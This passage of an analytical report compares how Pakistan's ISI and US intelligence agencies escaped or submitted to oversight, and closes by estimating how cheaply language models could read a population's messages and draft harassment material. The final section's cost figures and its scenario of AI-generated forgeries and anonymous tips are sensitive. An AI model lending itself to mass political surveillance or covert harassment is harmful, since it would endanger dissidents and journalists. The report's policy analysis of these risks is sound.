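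The evidence that the ISI helped to organise these protests is much weaker than the evidence about 1990. Only ISI cars could move freely through the blocked areas, and the president of Khan's party reported that Khan said he had settled the matter with the security establishment. There is no bank record or confession. The army's gain doesn't prove much either, because the army tends to benefit from any quarrel among politicians that it is asked to settle, even one it did nothing to cause.

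During the same protests, the military told the owners of large media companies to support the sit-ins, according to the journalist Neeha Ansari, whose account Grare relies on. The agencies also recruit informants among reporters. Many journalists want good relations with the agencies, which have information and can help their careers, so Grare does not present them simply as victims.

Geo TV's treatment in 2014 shows what could happen to a news channel that openly accused the ISI. Hamid Mir, a Geo journalist and one of the best known on Pakistani television, survived an assassination attempt on 19 April, and the channel blamed the ISI. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif visited Mir in hospital. The next day the army chief, General Raheel Sharif, visited the ISI's headquarters to show support for its director. The defence ministry then recommended closing Geo for "bringing a national institution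 into disrepute", several rival news organisations joined the call, and the channel went off the air for a few weeks.

The episode is revealing even without proof of Geo's accusation. The ISI formally answered to the prime minister through the defence ministry, but the ministry sided with the agency against a channel whose journalist the prime minister had just visited.

### Six judges and what happened to them

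Courts have repeatedly failed to control the agencies, most plainly in Balochistan, a province with a separatist insurgency. Men there disappeared and their bodies turned up miles away. Human Rights Watch attributed most of the disappearances to the intelligence agencies and the Frontier Corps, a paramilitary force. In 2007 the chief justice threatened to summon the heads of the agencies, but a few days later he let them regularise the detentions instead. Grare counts more than 70 Supreme Court hearings on the province and says none produced a tangible result beyond publicity.

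On 25 March 2024, six of the Islamabad High Court's eight judges wrote to the Supreme Judicial Council, which disciplines judges, to complain that they were being pressured over politically important cases. Dawn reported that the pressure they described included the abduction and torture of relatives and secret surveillance inside their homes. The judges also asked whether intimidating judges was state policy. *Judges vs spies* (2025) notes that the allegations concerned ISI officials specifically.

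The Supreme Court took up the letter on its own initiative, using its *suo motu* power. That October, parliament passed the 26th constitutional amendment, which abolished this power and gave the government a role in choosing the chief justice, according to the EU asylum agency's *Major judicial and constitutional reforms*. One of the six, Justice Mohsin Akhtar Kayani, later said that "one letter has changed the entire system in Pakistan". Nukta interpreted this as a reference to the amendment in *Pakistan's Islamabad High Court judges protest unconstitutional transfer plans*. Kayani was not a neutral witness, and governments had other reasons to want a weaker Supreme Court, but the sequence suggests that the letter may have contributed to the amendment.

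Judges from provincial courts then moved to the Islamabad court. JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) called this a "takeover" meant to sideline judges who resisted the military. In November 2025, the 27th amendment created a Federal Constitutional Court to hear constitutional cases in place of the Supreme Court. It also let a judicial commission transfer high court judges without their consent.

The commission first used this power in April 2026. Dawn's *Three IHC judges shunted out to other courts* reports that it voted eleven to four to transfer Kayani to Lahore and Justice Saman Rafat Imtiaz to Sindh, and ten to five to transfer Justice Babar Sattar to Peshawar. All three had signed the 2024 letter. The majority saw no need to record its reasons or to hear the judges first, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. Salahuddin Ahmed, a lawyer quoted there, said that one signatory had repented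 and been forgiven, one had lost his post, and three had now been transferred against their will.

Civilians signed all of this. The Press Information Department's *Acting President approves transfer of Islamabad High Court judges on PM's advice* (2026) names the acting president as Yousuf Raza Gilani, who was prime minister when his government tried to take over the ISI in 2008. Zardari, who had welcomed that attempt, signed the 27th amendment as president. It is hard to say whether such men were obeying the army or had decided that an alliance with it suited them. The difference matters for the remedy because a government that benefits from pressure on judges will not use new powers over the ISI to stop it.

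A case in October 2026 offers similar evidence. An intelligence report stopped trade officers from leaving for posts abroad after they had passed an examination and an interview, won the prime minister's approval and finished their training. Their lawyer said the report contained no accusation, only a judgment that they were unsuitable. Mahmood (2026) reported in *How can an intelligence agency officer veto an appointment* that a judge struck down the ban in May, the federal government appealed, and the appeal judges asked how a sub-inspector from a secret agency could veto the prime minister's decision. Mahmood does not name the agency, and sub-inspector is a police rank, so it may well not have been the ISI. But the prime minister's own government went to court to defend the veto.

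### Four million telephones

In July 2024, the federal government weakened the rule that an agency needs special permission to monitor telephones. It gave ISI officers above a certain grade a general authorisation to intercept calls and messages in the interest of national security. The agencies already had the equipment to do this before the law changed.

Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes two systems. The Lawful Intercept Management System uses technology from a German company, Utimaco, and an Emirati one, Datafusion. Pakistan's telecommunications regulator makes private phone companies install it. An operator from the armed forces or the ISI can enter a telephone number to obtain the user's location, calls and text messages. The operator can also see which websites the user visits, but can read their content only if it is unencrypted. The second system, a firewall built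 with technology from the Chinese company Geedge Networks, can block websites and the VPNs people use to get around censorship.

Amnesty says the first system lets the government spy on more than four million people at any time. The EU asylum agency's *Authorities' surveillance capabilities, including online* explains that this figure comes from the regulator's testimony that phone companies must make it possible to monitor up to 2 per cent of their customers at once. The figure is therefore a measure of capacity and doesn't show how many people the ISI actually listens to. Pakistani law requires a warrant, but Amnesty found that the authorities often ignore this requirement. The government did not answer Amnesty's letters.

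A journalist who had published a story on corruption told Amnesty that officials went to people he had spoken to, even on WhatsApp, and asked why he had called. He now goes months without speaking to his family. His word is the only evidence for this account, but it illustrates that the ISI's methods do not always need secrecy, since such surveillance frightens people only if they know about it.

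### The army chief's immunity and the spy chief's sentence

The 27th amendment, which parliament passed by a two-thirds majority on 13 November 2025, also made the army chief the Chief of Defence Forces, with command over the navy and air force. According to JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) on the military clauses, the amendment lets five-star officers keep their rank, uniform and privileges for life, and gives them lifetime immunity from arrest and from civil and criminal proceedings. The army chief, Asim Munir, had become a field marshal, a five-star rank, after a clash with India that May.

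Before the vote, Dawn's *One chief to rule all military services* (2025) reported that ministers said the amendment merely formalised existing practice. They had a point, since no court had jailed an army chief for directing the ISI. But the amendment makes that practice harder for a new government to change, because undoing a constitutional guarantee requires another two-thirds majority. Asif Yasin Malik, a retired general and former defence secretary, told the newspaper that the amendment looked "tailored to benefit a specific individual".

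Four weeks later a military court sentenced Faiz Hameed, who had led the ISI while Imran Khan was prime minister, to 14 years in prison. No former ISI chief had gone to prison after a court-martial before. The army had detained him in August 2024, after the owner of a private housing development accused him of misconduct. The court convicted him of engaging in political activities, breaching the Official Secrets Act, misusing his authority and causing wrongful loss to others. The army said he had been given all his legal rights, including the right to choose his lawyers, according to Dawn's *Ex-spymaster Faiz Hameed sentenced to 14 years under Army Act* (2025).

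The army's spokesman had presented the case as proof that its internal accountability system works on evidence, and the information minister said the same after the verdict. Hameed's sentence is evidence that an ISI chief can be punished, but it was soldiers who arrested, tried and sentenced him, and his appeal went to the army chief, who can confirm, revise or overturn the sentence. The minister accused Hameed of acting as a political adviser to Khan's party after he retired, when the party was the army's main opponent. Durrani, by contrast, had admitted to meddling in an election on the winning side and gave interviews about it.

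### A state within a state?

The public record mostly shows that the ISI defies the government but obeys the army, and that the generals can discipline it. Journalists routinely call the agency a "state within a state", but that seems inaccurate. Army chiefs put money at its disposal in 1990, defended it against Gilani in 2008 and against Geo in 2014, and imprisoned one of its former directors in 2025. When a prime minister appointed a director the army did not want, the army worked around him.

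Grare therefore treats the ISI's independence as a product of the army's political power. He argues that the agencies matter most when the army meets resistance it cannot overcome by constitutional means, as it did after 2008, when the main parties agreed not to let the military play them off against each other. Using the ISI also lets the generals influence the press and politics without taking responsibility. His account fits the evidence better than the popular phrase does. It still allows for some lower-level officers acting on their own, which Gul partly admitted and outsiders cannot measure. Hameed's alleged dealings with Khan's party also suggest that a director may not always be loyal to the army.

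The ISI does not fit neatly into Keller's scheme, because it takes its aims neither from the elected government nor purely from its own administrators. Unlike Hoover's FBI, it is backed by an army, and this difference affects almost everything about how each agency escaped control.

| | Hoover's FBI | ISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could punish the director | Presidents and attorneys general, who feared the political cost | The army chief |
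| Main protection | Hoover's public standing and friends in Congress | The army's power over governments |
| Need for secrecy | High, since exposure would destroy that standing | Lower, since overseers who know still cannot act |
| After exposure | A Senate inquiry, and the collapse of Hoover's reputation | A verdict 22 years late, and transfers for judges who complained |

Hoover's protection at the FBI was personal, so it ended with him, and Congress could investigate the Bureau in 1975 without fearing an armed response. The ISI has changed directors many times without becoming easier for civilians to control, because the army backs each new one. But the army has also always been able to restrain the ISI, while the FBI had nobody outside the Bureau to restrain it when attorneys general ignored what its agents did. An army that wanted its spies out of politics could therefore probably get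 them out faster than Washington managed with Hoover.

Pakistan's laws already forbid much of what the ISI does, so new laws alone would achieve little. In 2009 Grare thought a patient government with foreign help could reassert control by prosecuting illegal acts, keeping former ISI officers out of the civilian agencies and building a police force able to take over counterterrorism. By 2015 he doubted that any degree of democratic control was possible in the foreseeable future, and described reform as much as a result of democracy as a condition for it. Even in Chile, where the military handed over power in 1990, elected governments took years to gain full control of the intelligence agencies.

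## The controls built after 1976 and how they have held

Reformers in Washington could discipline the intelligence agencies without risking a military coup. Congress and the Justice Department made most of the important rule changes between 1976 and 1978, after the Church Committee published its findings.

### What each reform was meant to fix

Before 1976, a few friendly committee chairmen, such as John Rooney, supervised the agencies in private. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976 and the House followed in July 1977, each with its own staff and a say over the agencies' budgets. A 1980 law requires the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", though a president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert action to eight congressional leaders. Since 1991, presidents have had to approve covert action in writing, so there is a record that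 they authorized it.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) stopped attorneys general from approving national security wiretaps on their own. The government must generally show a judge probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The chief justice chooses the eleven federal judges who sit on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. They usually hear only the government's side, though since 2015 they have been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy.

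Attorney General Edward Levi's guidelines of 1976 gave the FBI a written limit of the kind Harlan Stone had set in 1924. Agents could open a full domestic security investigation only if specific facts pointed to violence and a breach of the law. But the guidelines were only an attorney general's instructions, and Levi's successors loosened them in 1983, 2002 and 2008. Since 2008 agents have been able to open an "assessment" of a person without any factual grounds for suspicion.

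In 1976, Congress limited the FBI director to a single ten-year term so that nobody could again stay for 48 years. Ten years is also longer than two presidential terms, which makes it less likely that every new president will install their own director. But the law does not protect a director from dismissal. Bill Clinton fired William Sessions in 1993, and Donald Trump fired James Comey in 2017 while the Bureau was investigating links between his campaign and Russia.

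Inspectors general, who report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency, were supposed to give overseers a source of information inside each agency. Congress created the first group in 1978. It gave the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels.

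Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board much later, in 2004, to check whether counterterrorism programmes respected Americans' rights. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks had recommended it. The board became an independent agency in 2007, with five members, no more than three from the same party. It got its first full-time chairman only in May 2013, a few weeks before Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance.

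### The telephone records

In October 2001 President George W. Bush, relying on his own authority, ordered the NSA to collect the records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone had said. The administration told the leaders of the intelligence committees about the program. In May 2006 the surveillance court began approving the collection, accepting that practically every American's records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Its judges renewed the order about every ninety days.

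Analysts were allowed to search the records only for numbers they had reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met that test. The government had been describing the list inaccurately to the court since 2006. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the safeguard "has never functioned effectively". He let the collection continue, but for six months he made the NSA ask the court's permission before each search.

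Some members of Congress knew more about the programme than others. The intelligence and judiciary committees received briefings. Before the votes to renew Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the administration supplied a classified description for all members to read, but in 2011 the leaders of the House intelligence committee did not tell other House members that it was available. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, knew about the programme but could not reveal it without breaking secrecy rules.

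On 12 March 2013, at a public hearing, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden's staff had sent him the question the day before, and afterwards they gave him a chance to correct his answer, which he did not take. In June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. On 5 June the *Guardian* published a court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Clapper then wrote to the committee that his answer had been "clearly erroneous". Nobody prosecuted him, and he stayed in office until January 2017.

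In January 2014 the oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the Section 215 bulk collection programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Three of its five members also thought the programme had no valid legal basis. A federal appeals court agreed in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended it the following month.

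Two presidents, more than a dozen judges and the committees' leaders had secretly approved the NSA's collection of the records, so the agency was not acting on its own. Clapper's answer misled the public and the members of Congress who did not know about the programme, but not Wyden. With the list of 17,835 numbers, however, the agency broke the court's rule and gave the court a false account of what it was doing.

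### The CIA and the Senate's files

The CIA's interrogation of suspected terrorists also began with a president's authority. In September 2001, Bush allowed the agency to detain suspects, and in August 2002, Justice Department lawyers approved waterboarding and other brutal methods. The CIA briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees soon afterwards but did not tell the other members until September 2006. In 2009, after learning that CIA officers had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, the Senate committee opened a full inquiry.

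The CIA insisted that the Senate's investigators read its documents, more than six million pages, on a network it ran in a building it leased in Virginia. The investigators had a separate part of the network for their own work. They found an internal review among the documents, written for the former director Leon Panetta, that supported some of their harshest findings. The CIA disputed those findings in its official reply to the Senate committee in June 2013. The investigators took a printed copy of part of the review back to the Senate. CIA officers suspected that the investigators had obtained the review improperly, and searched the Senate's side of the network in January 2014.

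John Brennan, the CIA's director, told the committee's leaders about the search on 15 January. The agency's acting general counsel then asked the Justice Department to consider whether the investigators had committed a crime. His own name appeared more than 1,600 times in their study. On 11 March the committee's chairwoman, Dianne Feinstein, described all this in a speech to the Senate. Brennan replied the same day, saying the idea of the CIA hacking into Senate computers was "beyond the scope of reason".

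In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the Senate's files, and that the complaint about the investigators had been based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to Feinstein. The Justice Department charged nobody on either side. Brennan appointed a review board of three CIA officers and two outsiders, which advised against disciplining anyone. The board had some grounds for leniency, because the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed who could look at which files, but the CIA had still spied on a committee that oversees it while that committee was investigating it.

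The post-1976 controls exposed the search within months, and the committee published a summary of its study that December. But the controls were much weaker at punishing anyone. In the opening section's inequality, p (detection) was high and q (punishment) was close to zero. President Obama could have dismissed Brennan, but said he had full confidence in him.

### The FBI's searches under Section 702

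Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, let the agencies collect foreigners' calls and messages from American companies without a court order for each target. Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence sent the surveillance court the categories of information they wanted and their rules for handling it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) estimated that there were 349,800 targets in 2025. When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too, and FBI employees can use the American's name, telephone number or email address to search what the Bureau receives.

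FBI staff may search data collected under Section 702 for information about Americans only if specific facts make the search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The Justice Department's lawyers began to see a sharp rise in improper searches around 2016, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the way the FBI applied its rules violated both Section 702 and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The FBI changed its systems and training in 2019, but serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021.

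Some of these searches involved politics. FBI staff ran more than 20,000 on people connected with groups suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, according to the encyclopedia entry *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The Justice Department later judged these searches unlikely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A court opinion released in 2023 described another search covering more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran it said that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but the department found that only eight of the search terms were sufficiently connected to such attempts.

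In 2021 and 2022 the FBI began requiring advance approval for sensitive searches and stopped including Section 702 data in employees' searches by default, so employees had to select it. In 2023 it introduced escalating penalties for repeated carelessness. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 wrote many of these rules into law. It also requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search on an American and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days.

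| Year to November | FBI searches on Americans | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million, including repeats | Written reasons and new training since 2019 |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Changed default, approval for sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated violations |
| 2024 | 5,518 | New law from April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | New law all year |

The 2021 figure is not comparable with the others because the FBI had not yet removed repeated searches from its count. Counted the old way, the 2022 total was about 204,000, still 94 per cent lower than the year before. The number then fell by another 94 per cent between 2022 and 2025. HSToday reported that compliance also improved, with 96 per cent of searches following the rules in the first audit after the reforms of 2021 and 2022, up 14 percentage points.

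But the official counts include only what the FBI records as a search. According to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, Justice Department officials learned in August 2024 that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let employees look for Americans' messages without anyone counting the searches. The center's researcher Goitein (2026) told Congress that it is still unknown how many of these searches there were and how many broke the rules. The 2024 figure in the table is therefore too low by an unknown amount.

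The inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer seemed to be running improper searches widely, and that most remaining violations were administrative slips such as typing errors. He had only a year of evidence and would not predict that the improvement would last. He relied on the Justice Department's audits, which cover searches the FBI itself identifies as being about Americans. Several FBI and department officials also told him they feared that agents were now avoiding searches they ought to run and could miss a threat.

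These violations were a form of agency autonomy, but unlike with COINTELPRO, there is no sign that a director planned them. The Justice Department's lawyers attributed many to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rule, though that was not the whole explanation. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the FBI's lawyers disagreed with the Justice Department about what the rule meant. The Bureau also kept pressing, without success, to use the data to vet possible informants. The court could have ended the FBI's access at any time, but as in 2009, it demanded fixes and renewed its approval.

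### Glennon's double government

Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, offers an explanation for why overseers so rarely stop a programme. In *National Security and Double Government* (2014), he asks why Obama continued most of Bush's security policy after campaigning against much of it. He argues that the United States has two sets of institutions. In his account, the public sees Congress, the president and the courts, but several hundred senior officials in the military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies make most security decisions. Glennon calls these officials "Trumanites", after President Truman, who signed the law that created the CIA.

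He does not think there is a conspiracy. The officials know more than the politicians and will get the blame if they miss an attack, so they tend to describe threats as serious and recommend doing more. A president or senator takes a far larger personal risk by rejecting that advice than by accepting it. Judges defer to both the officials and the politicians. Elected institutions therefore mostly approve what the officials propose, which makes the policy look democratic. The surveillance court refused only 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, which seems to support him.

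A count of refusals misses part of the court's effect. Judge Walton told senators in 2013 that about a quarter of the applications over three months had changed substantially after the court reviewed them. In February 2025 the court also rejected the government's first plan to use Section 702 against drug traffickers, and approved it only after the agencies tightened their rules on Americans' information.

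In *Power and Constraint* (2012), Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard professor who worked in Bush's Justice Department, offers another explanation for Obama's policies. He argues that by 2009, courts, Congress, government lawyers and the press had already forced Bush to change his most extreme policies. The policies Obama inherited had more legal and political support, so he had less reason to reverse them.

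It is hard to choose between these accounts when officials and politicians agree, because a president who wants a programme looks just like one who defers to the people proposing it. Glennon's theory works best for programmes that stay secret. It fits the telephone records programme well until 2013, but Congress ended that programme within two years of the public learning about it. Events since January 2025 are harder to explain with his theory, because a president has dismissed security officials and watchdogs at will, and Congress has let a law expire that the agencies badly wanted.

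### The watchdogs dismissed in 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after his second inauguration, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general by email. One was the inspector general of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The Justice Department's inspector general, whose office reviews the FBI, kept his post. The law requires a president to give Congress thirty days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. Congress had strengthened that rule in 2022, partly because in 2020 Trump had fired the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint against the president.

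Eight of those dismissed sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give the required notice and fire them again. Congress had required the president to explain such dismissals, but the ruling left no practical penalty for failing to do so.

Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, which left it with one member and no quorum for formal decisions. Two of the three sued, and in May Judge Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's list in 2009, ruled their removal unlawful. An appeals court suspended his ruling that summer. In September the one-member board still published a review, which concluded that the agencies had brought their privacy policies into line with a presidential order.

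The FBI was also weakening its own watchdog, the Office of Internal Auditing, which was created in 2020 because of the Section 702 violations. The office had always been short of staff. In March 2025 its employees learned that it would become part of another division and lose its assistant director, who resigned the next month.

### What the Supreme Court decided in June 2026

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. This overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had protected such commissioners since 1935. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone else who exercises it must answer to the president. The ruling probably reaches dozens of similar agencies, according to the Congressional Research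 Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection.

The decision changes little for the heads of the security agencies, because presidents could already dismiss them. It matters more for the people who oversee the agencies. The law that created the privacy board never said its members were protected from dismissal, and after *Slaughter* a court is unlikely to infer that they are. The members could still argue that they do not exercise the kind of power the Court had in mind, because the board issues no regulations and brings no lawsuits. The Court also left open whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officers and career civil servants. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, predicted "chaos" as courts and agencies tried to work that out.

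The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond by requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. That might restrain a commission that regulates companies, but it would make an oversight board easier to disable. A president who wants less scrutiny can remove enough members to leave the board without a quorum, as Trump did with the privacy board.

### Section 702 after its expiry

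Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but the collection continues. The surveillance court had approved another year of it on 17 March, and the law keeps such approvals in force until they run out, so companies still have to hand over data. According to the government, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026).

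Renewal failed partly because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official who had accused several of the president's opponents of mortgage fraud, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to extend the law while he was due to take over, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). Trump further complicated renewal by linking it to an election bill. Days before the deadline, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order that would fill the gap. Their request is a strong example of what Glennon describes, since overseers were helping to preserve a power that Congress was about to let lapse.

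Most members of Congress voted or negotiated without knowing what the court had found in March. Wyden (2026) told other senators in April that the court's opinion described "major compliance problems". The judge objected to tools that agencies had built to process the raw messages, according to the *New York Times*, as cited in The American Prospect (2026). This looks like a repeat of the FBI's 2024 filtering problem, though the public cannot check. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, one from each party, asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May. It did not, and in June Wyden (2026) had to describe the abuses in a classified letter that senators could read only in a secure room. The 2024 law gives officials 180 days to review significant opinions for release. That period ended in mid-September, and the opinion was still secret in early December, according to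 *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The three top officials responsible for intelligence and law enforcement asked Congress in November to restore Section 702. Supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil liberties groups object, and want the government to get a court order before it searches for Americans' messages. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, while Wyden is resisting any renewal without major reforms.

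### A president who can dismiss anyone

Supporters of *Slaughter* see it as a cure for agency autonomy. Lucas and O’Neil (2026), in *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State*, welcomed the end of a precedent that had protected officials the president wanted to remove. Their argument has some merit, since Hoover lasted so long because presidents were unwilling to face the consequences of removing him. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, observes that concentrating responsibility in the president also makes it clearer whom the public should hold to account. That helps less with secret agencies, because voters cannot blame a president for actions they do not know about.

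Making officials easier to dismiss raises the chance that misconduct is punished, but a president who fires inspectors also lowers the chance that it is discovered. Suppose an agency's overseers have a 50 per cent chance of noticing an unauthorised programme and a 20 per cent chance of punishing it once they notice, and the penalty is 100. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10. If a stronger president raises the chance of punishment to 80 per cent and keeps the inspectors, the expected penalty rises to 40. If the president also removes the inspectors and the chance of discovery drops to 10 per cent, it falls to 8. The figures are invented, but they show how a president could gain the power to dismiss everyone and still have less control of the agency than before.

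The same power makes it easier to turn an agency into a political police force. Refusing an improper order to investigate the president's opponents is also disobedience, so a higher q makes it riskier too. Hoover's limits on burglary obstructed the Huston Plan partly because Nixon found him hard to dismiss. Congress seems to have had this danger in mind in 2024, when it barred political appointees from approving the FBI's most sensitive Section 702 searches. But the career officials who approve them instead are a safeguard only if the president cannot easily replace them.

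An inspector general who answers to the president can still help the president detect when an agency disobeys. But an inspector general needs protection from the president to expose the president's own misuse of an agency, and that protection has become much weaker since January 2025. The president cannot dismiss Congress, where Republicans lose control of both chambers in January 2027, about ten weeks before the court's approval for Section 702 collection expires on 17 March.

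## How AGI could free an agency from its dependence on staff

Presidents who can dismiss anyone still need people to carry out their orders, and so do intelligence chiefs who defy presidents. This need has limited security agencies in two ways. Staff are expensive, so an agency can closely watch only a small part of the population. Staff can also refuse an order, leak a document or testify, so chiefs can never be sure that a secret will last. AGI would make surveillance much cheaper, but whether it would leave an agency without witnesses is less certain.

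### The staff that surveillance used to need

The FBI learned about domestic groups mainly from people inside them. The General Accounting Office found that the Bureau had used informants in 83 per cent of the domestic intelligence cases it sampled. Agents had to recruit, pay and question each informant, and someone then had to read the resulting reports. The Church Committee described a report from inside the women's liberation movement that listed every woman who attended meetings. Another report described the movement as simply wanting women to have a life beyond marriage and children, but still recommended that the Bureau keep investigating. In 1970 the Bureau ordered its agents to investigate every member of Students for a Democratic Society, a large antiwar group, and every Black Student Union, whether or not it had taken part in any disorder.

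East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, took this approach much further. In 1989, in a country of 16.4 million people, it had about 91,000 full-time employees (one for every 180 inhabitants) and 189,000 informants (one for every 87). Some of the employees were bodyguards, passport officers or foreign spies, so not all of them were watching East Germans. At the same ratio, an American agency would need about 1.9 million full-time staff, roughly fifty times as many as the FBI has.

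### The price of reading a million people's messages

Suppose an agency wants to read everything that a million people write and receive, and that this comes to 10,000 words a day per person, or 10 billion in total. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the agency needs about 83,000 readers, even if none ever takes a day off. That is nearly as many people as the Stasi employed in East Germany, which had 16 times the population.

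A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens, so the same material comes to about 13.3 billion tokens a day. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI charges $0.10 for every million tokens its GPT-6 Luna model reads and $0.50 for every million it writes. OpenAI sells Luna for routine work such as summarising and extracting information. Using it to read the messages would cost about $1,330 a day, and having it also write a 100-word note on each person would add about $70, for a total of $1,400.

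The table compares this with more capable models. The price of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models on sale, comes from *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on a price-tracking site. The cost of human readers is based on an assumed $60,000 a year each.

| Reader | Price per million tokens, read / written | Cost per year for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| 83,000 people | – | $5 billion |
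| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $41 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $10 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.5 million |

Luna could read the messages of all 340 million Americans for about $174 million a year, a tiny part of the American intelligence budget of more than $70 billion. Astra would cost about $14 billion for the same work. An agency would therefore probably have a cheap model read everything and pass only the most interesting messages to an expensive one. If Luna passed on one message in a thousand, Astra's share of the work would cost about $14 million.

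These costs are likely to keep falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The rate is about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After two years, a 13-fold annual fall would cut the cost of reading at Astra's level from $41 million to about $240,000, while a 5-fold fall would cut it to $1.6 million.

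The figures are rough. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. An agency would also run the models on its own classified computers, so it would pay for hardware and electricity instead of OpenAI's commercial rates. But even if the true cost were 100 times the figure for Luna, it would be about $51 million a year, one per cent of the cost of human readers.

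Low costs also weaken legislators' control of the budget. An agency could not hire 83,000 readers without requesting the money and being asked why it needed them, but it could hide half a million dollars in almost any programme. In the opening section's inequality, cheap surveillance raises G, the agency's gain from acting without permission, because the agency no longer has to give up much else to pay for the surveillance.

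### Access, false alarms and arrests

A model can read only what the agency has collected. Phone companies can hand over ordinary calls and text messages, but many messaging services encrypt messages so that even the company cannot read them. The Stasi's informants could also report what people said at work or over dinner, which nobody had written down. An agency would have to break into people's phones or plant microphones to get these messages and conversations, and the $1,400 does not cover either.

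False alarms would be a bigger problem for an agency that really wanted to prevent attacks. Suppose 100 of the million people are planning violence, and the model identifies 99 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The model would produce 99 correct names and about 10,000 wrong ones. If an officer needed a week to check each name, the agency would need about 200 officers for a year. The agency could use AI for some of those checks, but a model that had misread somebody's messages might well misread them again.

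Errors matter much less to a political police force, because critics of the government usually say what they think in public, and the agency loses little by adding the wrong person to a list. According to the Church Committee, when an FBI field office concluded that an adviser to Martin Luther King was not a communist sympathiser, headquarters told it to keep investigating because the office had found no "substantial evidence that he is anti-Communist". Using AGI to read large amounts of text would therefore help an agency more with harassing its government's opponents than with catching terrorists.

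Somebody also has to act on what the model finds. Arresting people, following them and searching their homes still takes officers, at least until robots can do it. But COINTELPRO relied heavily on anonymous letters, forged documents and tips to employers, all of which a language model can write. FBI headquarters approved only 2,370 actions in fifteen years, partly because an agent had to think of each one and a supervisor had to review it. With AGI, an agency could plan that many in a day, each tailored to what it had read in the target's messages.

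### Insiders who talked and insiders who did not

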